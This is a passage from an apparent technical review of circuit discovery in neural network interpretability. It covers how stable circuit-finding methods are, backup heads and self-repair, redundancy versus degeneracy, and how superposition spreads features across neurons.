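The difference can reverse a ranking. In a counterexample from the paper, the signal on edge A rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. Its true contribution is 2/3, because the large middle rise has no effect on the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. Edge B rises by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, and both methods correctly give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, while CEAP correctly ranks B above A. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their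 contributions are additive.

They tested both methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, taking four samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the existing scores and looks for the edges that survive every reasonable cut-off. It starts with a graph for a single prompt, in which the units are learned features, and prunes it with several pairs of thresholds, one for features and one for edges. It then records the fraction of the pruned graphs that contain each edge, and the edges that appear in all of them form the *consensus circuit*. Some pairs must combine a strict feature threshold with a loose edge threshold, and others must do the reverse. Otherwise each pruned graph would contain the next, and the consensus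 would just be the smallest graph.

The graphs pruned with nine different pairs of thresholds overlapped by an average of only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Each set of nine came from the same scores for the same prompt, so the thresholds caused all the disagreement. The consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the nine graphs combined, yet its edges accounted for 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

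Parekh also tested whether the consensus features affect the output, by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features in the combined graphs. The small set of consensus features is clearly important, but it produces only 57% of the effect of the full set.

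In one analysis, a core of 625 edges carried 78% of the weight, but the rest was spread so thinly that reaching 96% took 36,350 edges. A consensus can also fail completely if a network has interchangeable circuits. In the ten-part redundant network described earlier, the two circuits ACDC can find share no parts, so their consensus is empty.

Some circuits are stable to begin with. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between three runs with different seeds and prompts. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors built from them to steer the model's behaviour were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so changing a few edges makes little difference. Someone who only wants to steer the model may not need to know exactly which edges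 belong to the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset, though a stable circuit can still be the wrong one.

### Several mechanisms under one task name

More data cannot produce a single mechanism if the model uses several across the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed how easily a search can hide such differences. They used addition and entity binding, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently. In entity binding, the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then say what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on each task and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5% of the edges each time.

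| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did both tasks at least as well as the specialized circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had combined two circuits, which could not be seen from the faithfulness score. EAP-IG produced the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair. Plain EAP produced it in seven of nine, and one of the exceptions was a mixed circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. A budget of 5% makes combining circuits easier because it allows tens of thousands of edges in a model of this size.

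The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name, and found a circuit for each variant. A circuit *transfers* to another variant if it does about as well on that variant's prompts as that variant's own circuit. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7.

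When circuits transfer in only one direction, it is unclear how their mechanisms are related. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit, however, worked well on questions about the first. All the circuits had the same number of edges, so size doesn't explain the difference. The eighth box's circuit might contain the first box's mechanism plus something extra, or the two mechanisms might only partly overlap.

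The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but most of the failures are partial. When the researchers replaced the names in IOI with labels such as "Person X", GPT-2 small's original circuit scored 0.56 on the new prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.83. In another case the shortfall was 5.9 percentage points, barely above the 5.3 that the researchers allowed for noise. They allowed for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuits, so some of the failures could be due to unstable estimates of the circuits.

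The overlaps support the same conclusion. Circuits for two variants had a median overlap of 0.54 when they transferred in both directions, 0.55 when they transferred in one, and 0.45 when they transferred in neither. Two circuits found from separate halves of the *same* variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58, while random circuits of this size overlapped by 0.026. So most of the disagreement between circuits for different variants also appears between circuits for a single variant.

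Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division when they used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Applying one prompt's circuit to another could even make the model favour the wrong form of the verb. This happened when the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was applied to "The teachers the parent", whose own circuit overlapped with it by 0.126.

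This result need not conflict with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrase in Méloux and colleagues' study, because the two results measure different things. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, because their prompts for it were too simple. On the other tasks, they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If two datasets contain a similar mixture of templates, their averages can agree closely even when individual prompts use different circuits. Their circuits were also much smaller, often around 20 edges, compared with more than 700 for each of the two prompts above. Many templates could share a few strong edges and differ in the rest.

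The templates require different computations, which may explain the two groups. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its number is already available where the model makes its prediction. In the sentence about the senators, attention heads have to move that information from an earlier position. By my count, the noun that changes between the original and corrupted prompts is the last word in six of the fifteen pairs of templates. The paper doesn't report which templates fell into which group, so this explanation is only a guess.

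The near-zero overlap also isn't universal. For the greater-than task, most templates formed a continuum instead of separate groups. In an ordinary model trained on code, circuits for different templates overlapped by an average of 0.37 on one task and 0.39 on another. Training a model with sparse weights didn't merge them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. They propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make the circuits cleaner, but each task would then have a single circuit by definition.

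Whether a task's computation is distributed depends largely on how the number of circuits grows as prompts are phrased in new ways. If a few circuits cover nearly all phrasings, the computation is still sparse. If each new template adds another circuit, every prompt may use a small part of the network while the task as a whole uses most of it. An experimenter who averaged over prompts would then have trouble distinguishing this from a computation that is distributed on every prompt.

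### How much disagreement is left

Noise alone has a predictable effect on agreement between methods. Suppose two methods are looking for the same circuit, and each run recovers a fraction $a$ of its edges and fills the remaining places with stray edges that no other run selects. Any two runs then have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{a^2}{2-a^2},$$

whether they come from the same method or from two equally accurate ones.

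On the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, ACDC agreed with EAP and EAP-IG only somewhat less than with its own reruns, so noise could account for much of that disagreement. Noise is a less convincing explanation of the overlap of 0.16 between EAP-IG's and RelP's neurons in Li and Subramani's study. For noise alone to produce such a low overlap, the methods would have to agree with themselves about that little, but EAP-IG's edge circuits overlap with each other by 0.56 to 0.58 in the studies above. This comparison is rough because the units and models differ.

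The remaining disagreement could still come from the measurement. EAP-IG and RelP were run in different directions in that study, and using more prompts would only make each method converge on its own answer. Results on the compiled models show that matching the procedure across methods can remove this kind of disagreement, at least when the true circuit is simple.

Separating the inputs helps in some cases. Wu and colleagues report that circuits within a single template are usually highly similar. Rai and colleagues tried to separate the inputs automatically by grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer, the groups mostly matched the variants. Four of the seven then gave clearly separate circuits, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other pairs, the grouping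 was not consistently better than a random split. None of these studies compared two different methods after improving the estimator, separating the inputs and matching the ablations, so nobody has yet measured how much disagreement would remain.

Instability also depends on the network's structure, so it isn't purely a fault of the experiment. Noise may determine which edges a method returns, but the structure explains why noise can change the selection. If a few edges accounted for nearly all of the network's performance on the task, their scores would be much higher than the rest, and moderate noise wouldn't change which edges a method selects. Instability requires many edges with similar scores near the cut-off. Distributed computation produces such scores, and so does redundant computation when ablating each part alone gives the same low score.

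*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible analysis choices on one task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But their functions agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every analysis finds the same mechanism and only draws its boundary differently. Functional disagreement was greatest among the smallest circuits, so some of it may come from circuits too small to work.

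Sample size can help separate these possibilities. Méloux and colleagues distinguish an unstable estimator, whose circuit changes with the sample, from a *non-identifiable* circuit, which even unlimited data could not single out because other circuits fit equally well. This can happen in toy networks. Non-identifiability would make the estimated circuit unstable in practice, but so would ordinary noise in a small sample. With more prompts, edges whose true scores differ slightly will settle into a fixed order, while edges with equal true scores never will. A settled order still doesn't rule out distributed computation, since many small contributions can differ slightly in size.

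Disagreement should therefore count as persistent only if several conditions hold. Each method should find a similar circuit when it is rerun on new samples, and Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resamples. The methods should use the same units, ablation and circuit size, on prompts that appear to share a mechanism. As the number of prompts grows, the overlap between the methods' circuits should stay well below the overlap between each method's own circuits across resamples. Both circuits should be faithful on new prompts. If two small circuits meet all these conditions and share few edges, noise no longer explains the disagreement well, and the network may have more than one way to do the task.

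## The view that the model has several interchangeable circuits

Two methods can return different circuits and both be right, if the network has more than one small circuit for the behaviour.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The idea goes back to the hand analysis of IOI. Wang and colleagues found three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and ablated all three at once to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now pushing the output towards "Mary". The researchers named the eight strongest of these *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight closely resemble the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two copy "John".

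Measuring faithfulness would not have revealed the backup heads. A smaller circuit that left out both the backups and the heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 add more to the logit of the model's original answer. In the middle layers, changes later in the network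 restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Only part of that 70% came from other attention layers taking over. Late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that raised it was ablated. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from this change in the MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's *direct effect*, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct token, with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed it, in models of several families and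 sizes. But the repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

Much of this repair doesn't require a second circuit. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a helpful head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this amplification alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Ablation can also seem to trigger repair when it removes a later component's opposition to the head. Suppose a head raises the answer's logit by 1, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by lowering the logit by 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That counts as 70% self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

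Important heads also remain detectable when self-repair is only partial. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance varies so widely within a network that even a large reduction in a head's measured effect seldom changes whether it is counted as part of the circuit. For example, a head with a true effect of 3 still scores 0.9 if the network makes up for 70% of its loss. Self-repair is therefore a more plausible explanation when methods disagree about borderline heads, or about heads like the name movers, whose loss the network makes up for almost completely.

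### Why single ablations miss redundant parts

Ablating one component at a time misses perfect substitutes, as in the ten-part redundant network described earlier, and understates the importance of imperfect ones. If paths A and B can each carry the IOI task almost alone, and together do slightly better than either, then removing one lowers performance only slightly.

| Ablated | Logit difference | Drop |
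|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | – |
| Path A | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Path B | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 3.2 |

A head that always adds 0.5 to the output would rank above both paths, even though the network fails completely when both are removed. The drops from removing each path separately add up to 0.6, while removing both together causes a drop of 3.2.

One remedy is to ablate A first and then score everything else, which raises B's effect from 0.2 to 2.8. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and measuring how much each remaining head's effect grew. With ordinary single ablations, a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. With the name movers removed, this rose to 94%.

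That result confirms that the eight heads matter more once the name movers are removed, but their importance can grow for more than one reason. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly looked for compensating parts only after an ablation, and so mistook a permanent feature of the network for a response to the ablation. In its account, the compensating heads are *counterweights*, which already oppose the main heads in the intact model and weaken when those heads are ablated. On IOI, all seven heads that fitted its model of this process were counterweights.

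Weaker opposition can't account for the whole IOI result, however. If the name movers supplied all of the lead for "Mary" and the counterweights dropped to zero without them, the logit difference would also drop to zero, but it fell by only 5%. Something else must push towards "Mary" after the ablation, and the dispute is over how much of that push is new. A head is a backup in the strict sense only if it starts contributing after the ablation, because a head that was contributing all along belongs in the original circuit.

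### Every circuit in a small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of inferring alternative circuits from ablations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted, and found that 85 gave the right answer on every test input.

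The researchers then asked what algorithm each circuit carries out. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, so they looked for every assignment of gates to a circuit's neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that match its steps. They tested each match by replacing an internal value with its value on another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two of 56 formulas for XOR, but both passed perfectly, with 159 matches in total. Standard tests therefore allowed conflicting answers about which neurons produce the output and what those neurons compute.

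The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. The true numbers are higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

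These counts don't measure how many *separate* mechanisms a network has. If six connections make no difference to the answer, adding any combination of them to a working circuit gives another working circuit, for a total of 64 including the original. Most of the 85 XOR circuits could therefore be variations on a few. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since a completely different explanation shouldn't be rejected merely because it uses one more neuron.

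The toy networks also had far more capacity than their task required. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates up to four, then did not change significantly. A language model learns a vast number of tasks with shared parts, so it may have less room for spare circuits than a network that only computes XOR, although it is also far larger.

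### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in real language models, using the copying task described earlier. The model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and must produce the target. Four versions of the task used tokens of different frequency levels, from rare to common, and a fifth, the control, mixed frequencies. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each version in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

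Circuits for different versions overlapped less than circuits from repeated searches on the same version. The gap was only 0.013 to 0.032 but was statistically reliable in every model. From overlap alone, one might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges shared by the circuits for all five versions and added the edges found for one version. If those extra edges were specialized, they should have helped mainly on that version. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own version and by an average of 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other versions was 81–97% as large as the gain on the edges' own version. Circuits from repeated searches were equally interchangeable. Each did about as well on another search's test prompts as on its own, even in Pythia-1.4B,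 where only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches.

Edges that appeared for at least three of the five versions were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters. A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, also produced circuits that had different edges but transferred well between versions.

In Pythia-1.4B, transfer was weaker in one direction. Circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the difference. The pattern did not repeat in the agreement task.

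A test that cannot detect differences can make any two circuits look interchangeable, so the researchers built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue required copying from the prompt, and the other recalling a memorized pairing. In six of the ten, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same cue overlapped by 0.789 and worked on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 0.211, and the extra edges from one cue's circuit gave no benefit on the other cue's prompts. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this clearly separated.

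Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally different circuits implement the same computation. They are more cautious about whether the models contain several independent pathways, which their results neither establish nor exclude. One of their measurements is evidence against complete independence, because a second, wholly separate circuit should have kept working when the first was removed. Instead, removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most one correct answer in 225 for the rest.

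The models could still have alternatives at individual steps. Suppose one step can use either of two routes, and each search keeps one at random. Over five searches, one route must be kept at least three times, so the edges found in most searches always include a working route. The edges found in all five include one only if every search kept the same route, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening. Removing any circuit would still make the model fail at the task, because it would also remove the steps that have no alternative.

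The results in Pythia-1.4B fit this view, but imperfect searches for a single circuit would produce similar results. The edges common to all five versions recovered only 14% of a circuit's accuracy, while the edges common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. If each search independently finds a given edge 90% of the time, all five find it 59% of the time and at least three find it 99% of the time. Keeping only the edges found by all five would therefore lose many useful edges, while keeping those found by at least three would lose very few.

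Much of the variation is in the connections between components rather than in the components themselves. The connections common to all five versions gave an accuracy of 0.12–0.62, depending on the model. When the researchers restored every other outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy rose to 0.51–0.99. The circuits are therefore more like different wirings of many of the same components than separate mechanisms.

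### Groups of neurons that change the answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how many neurons in a small group are needed to change a model's answer. One question given to the model was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model must first identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

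He did this for 32 combinations of question and model, using three models with one to two billion parameters. Replacing all 12 neurons switched the preferred answer in 28 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it.

These disjoint subsets appeared mostly when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate answer. When this difference was below 4, disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and describes the finding as exploratory.

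The pattern could arise without any redundancy. Suppose replacing any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5, and these effects add up. If the lead is 2, replacing any five neurons switches the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, switching the answer requires replacing nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The number of disjoint groups then depends on how far the model is from changing its answer, even though the neurons work the same way in both cases.

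The measured effects were close to additive. A simple sum explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, and the joint effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Backup parts make the joint effect larger than the sum, as in the two-path example, where it was more than five times as large. A subset that switches the answer when changed is also different from a circuit that can produce the right answer. If changing either of two groups spoils the answer, the rest of the network doesn't compensate in either case.

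Yavuz's experiment might have missed backups, however, because he chose the 12 neurons by their individual effects, and neurons that look unimportant individually would seldom be chosen. His data therefore support the narrower claim that more than one group of neurons can change the answer. They are weaker evidence on whether a model has several circuits that can each do the task.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

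Biologists distinguish *redundancy*, in which identical parts serve the same function, from *degeneracy*, in which structurally different parts can do the same or similar things (*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*). Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally proposed degeneracy as a general feature of biological systems in 2001. In the genetic code, for example, different triplets of bases can specify the same amino acid. Neural circuits are a closer comparison. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks that produce the same pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity, with completely different ion channels and synapses. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm despite differences in structure.

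The backup heads in IOI fit degeneracy better than redundancy in the biologists' sense, since only half of them resemble the name movers. Rushing and Nanda note that the backups also have a role in the intact model, sometimes moving names on more general text. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one usually responds and removes the signal. Ablating that head would leave the signal for a later one.

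If that is right, gradient descent may not have produced a backup for IOI. Heads that do different jobs on most text would happen to be able to do the same job on these prompts. Two circuits that are interchangeable on IOI could then behave differently on other sentences, so a claim that circuits are interchangeable holds only for the kinds of prompts researchers have tested.

### When several circuits become distributed computation

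The number of interchangeable circuits doesn't determine whether a computation is distributed. Suppose a network has 100 equal parts and succeeds whenever at least $k$ of them work. Any $k$ parts then form a smallest possible circuit.

| Parts needed | Number of smallest circuits | Average overlap of two, about | Parts to ablate before the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.02 | 98 |
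| 10 | 17 trillion | 0.05 | 91 |
| 50 | 10²⁹ | 0.33 | 51 |
| 90 | 17 trillion | 0.82 | 11 |

The network that needs 10 parts has exactly as many smallest circuits as the one that needs 90. A tenth of the first network can do the task, whereas no small subset of the second can, which makes the second distributed under the definition used here. Between these two cases, the size of the smallest working circuit grows gradually, and there is no particular number of circuits at which a network becomes distributed.

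Low overlap between two faithful circuits is therefore evidence against this kind of distributed computation. If a circuit needs at least 90 of a network's 100 parts to do a task, any two working circuits share at least 80. Two working circuits can share almost nothing only if a small part of the network is enough for the task. Chen and colleagues obtained two nearly disjoint IOI circuits by penalizing overlap. These circuits are evidence against this kind of distribution, provided each does the task without help from the rest of the model.

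A network can have small circuits for a task even when no small set of parts is essential to it. If any three of the network's 100 parts are enough, 98 must be removed before the task fails. Someone could ablate one three-part circuit, then 31 more that share no parts, and see no change. For someone trying to remove the computation, it might as well be distributed, even though a small faithful circuit is easy to find.

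The evidence from language models doesn't seem to fit this extreme case. Ablating a single copying circuit, which on average contains 2.8% of the model's edges, stops Pythia-1.4B from copying. The evidence fits better with a model that has interchangeable parts at individual steps, which can also produce many circuits from few parts. For example, a task with five steps and three interchangeable parts for each step has 243 circuits but uses only 15 parts.

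The share of the network that all the circuits cover together is therefore more informative. The 15 copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B have a pairwise overlap of about 0.37. If the circuits are equal in size, each shares about 54% of its edges with any other, so each circuit after the first adds at most 46% of its edges to the total. Together they cover no more than about a fifth of the model's edges, and probably much less, because later circuits will mostly repeat edges from earlier ones.

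## The view that the circuit is small but measured in the wrong units

A computation can be sparse in one description and look distributed in another. A ship sailing north-east changes both its latitude and its longitude, but a single number tracks it on a chart whose grid is turned by 45 degrees. Attention heads and neurons are units of the architecture, and a network's computation need not line up with them. If it doesn't, a search over heads or neurons will find one mechanism spread over many units, each with a small score, and different methods will keep different units.

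### Features as overlapping directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a network's activations as a sum of *features*, which are properties of the input such as the gender of a word. Feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ in activation space. When features are present with strengths $x_i$, the activation vector is

$$h=\sum_i x_i W_i.$$

A space with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$, so a network can store far more features than it has neurons, though the features will interfere with each other somewhat.

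The researchers trained small networks to squeeze $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were usually present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks can also stop partway. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase, in which the stored features already overlap but others still have no direction at all.

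Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, $W^\top h$ is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The nonzero values for absent features are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the rest. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both present with strength 1, the value is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. After the bias and ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero output. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

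### What a search over neurons finds

Suppose four neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, store five features in these directions:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features A to D are perpendicular to one another, and E overlaps with all four. A later component reads feature A by multiplying each neuron's activation by A's entry for that neuron and adding up the results. Each neuron's contribution depends on which other features are present:

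| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Reading of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and E | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The mechanism is the same in every row, with one feature feeding one component. A method that zeroes neurons and keeps the two with the largest effects would return neurons 1 and 3 on a prompt that also contains B, and neurons 1 and 2 on a prompt that also contains C. The overlap between those circuits is 0.33. Substitution is steadier, since each neuron's contribution changes by 0.25 in every row if the corrupted prompt removes only A. But then all four neurons tie, and any two of them carry only half the signal.

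In a larger layer, small errors are enough to make two methods pick different neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute about 1% of a feature's effect, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each method measures these contributions with independent errors of the same size. If each method keeps its top ten neurons, the two sets will share only about three, for an overlap of about 0.2, and each set will carry about 11% of the effect. This circuit consists of a single feature, but it produces the same combination of low overlap and low faithfulness as a distributed computation.

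Ablating neurons also affects features other than the intended target. In the small example, zeroing neuron 1 disturbs the readings of all five features because the neuron is polysemantic.

### Storing features and computing with them

In these toy networks, superposition only helps to carry information through a bottleneck, but a circuit also has to compute something. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons a layer needs for a task called universal AND. The input is a list of $m$ features, at most $s$ of which are present. For every pair of features, some weighted sum of the neurons must show whether both are present, with an error below $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input.

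The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair of features, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A thousand features then need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives the AND of that pair.

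For example, suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each connected to a random 5% of the 1,000 features. About 25 neurons are then connected to both features in a given pair, and each neuron serves about 1,225 pairs. If only the two features in the pair are present, all 25 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one of them is present with one unrelated feature, only one or two of the 25 neurons are connected to both, so the average is about 0.05. The layer computes about half a million ANDs with a fiftieth of the neurons it would need if each AND had its own. Ablating one neuron weakens the ANDs of all 1,225 pairs it serves, but each by only about 4%. An AND that would be one gate in a diagram of the logic is therefore spread across about 25 polysemantic neurons in the network, each with a small effect.

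Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $s$, a layer can do this with

$$d=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\qquad\text{or}\qquad d=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

neurons, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and powers of $\log m$. The first bound applies when each input feature has its own coordinate, and the second when the inputs are themselves in superposition. With extra layers to correct the accumulating errors, a deep network of width $d$ can imitate a sparse logic circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

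They also prove that a wide enough layer makes every AND readable even when its weights are random. Training may therefore find such computations easily. But the result also means that being able to read an AND from a layer is no evidence that the network uses it.

These theorems show how few neurons can be enough. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on how many are needed. For a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logic, computing $m'$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons and $m'\log m'$ parameters, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Storing $m'$ features without computing them can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons, which is exponentially fewer.

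The two results seem to conflict because they count different things. Hänni and colleagues' layer makes about $m^2/2$ ANDs readable with far fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound allows, but Hänni and colleagues only require that suitable weighted sums exist, and they don't count the weights in those sums. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that Adler and Shavit's bound is on the number of parameters needed to cover a whole family of tasks, and that the number of neurons follows from it.

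The lower bound limits how much the choice of units can explain, because each small mechanism in superposition uses up parameters and a network can therefore hold only so many. But none of the theorems shows that trained language models compute this way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the same task in a toy model and reports dense circuits. In a search over neurons, these would appear even more distributed than the 25-neuron gates above.

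### A hundredfold difference from the choice of units

If superposition hides small circuits, learned features should reveal them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i v_i+b+\epsilon.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of a feature, $f_i$ is its strength, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. The error $\epsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to rebuild. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to find circuits for subject-verb agreement. About 100 units explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. With neurons as the units, explaining half of the behaviour took around 1,500 in Pythia-70M and around 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

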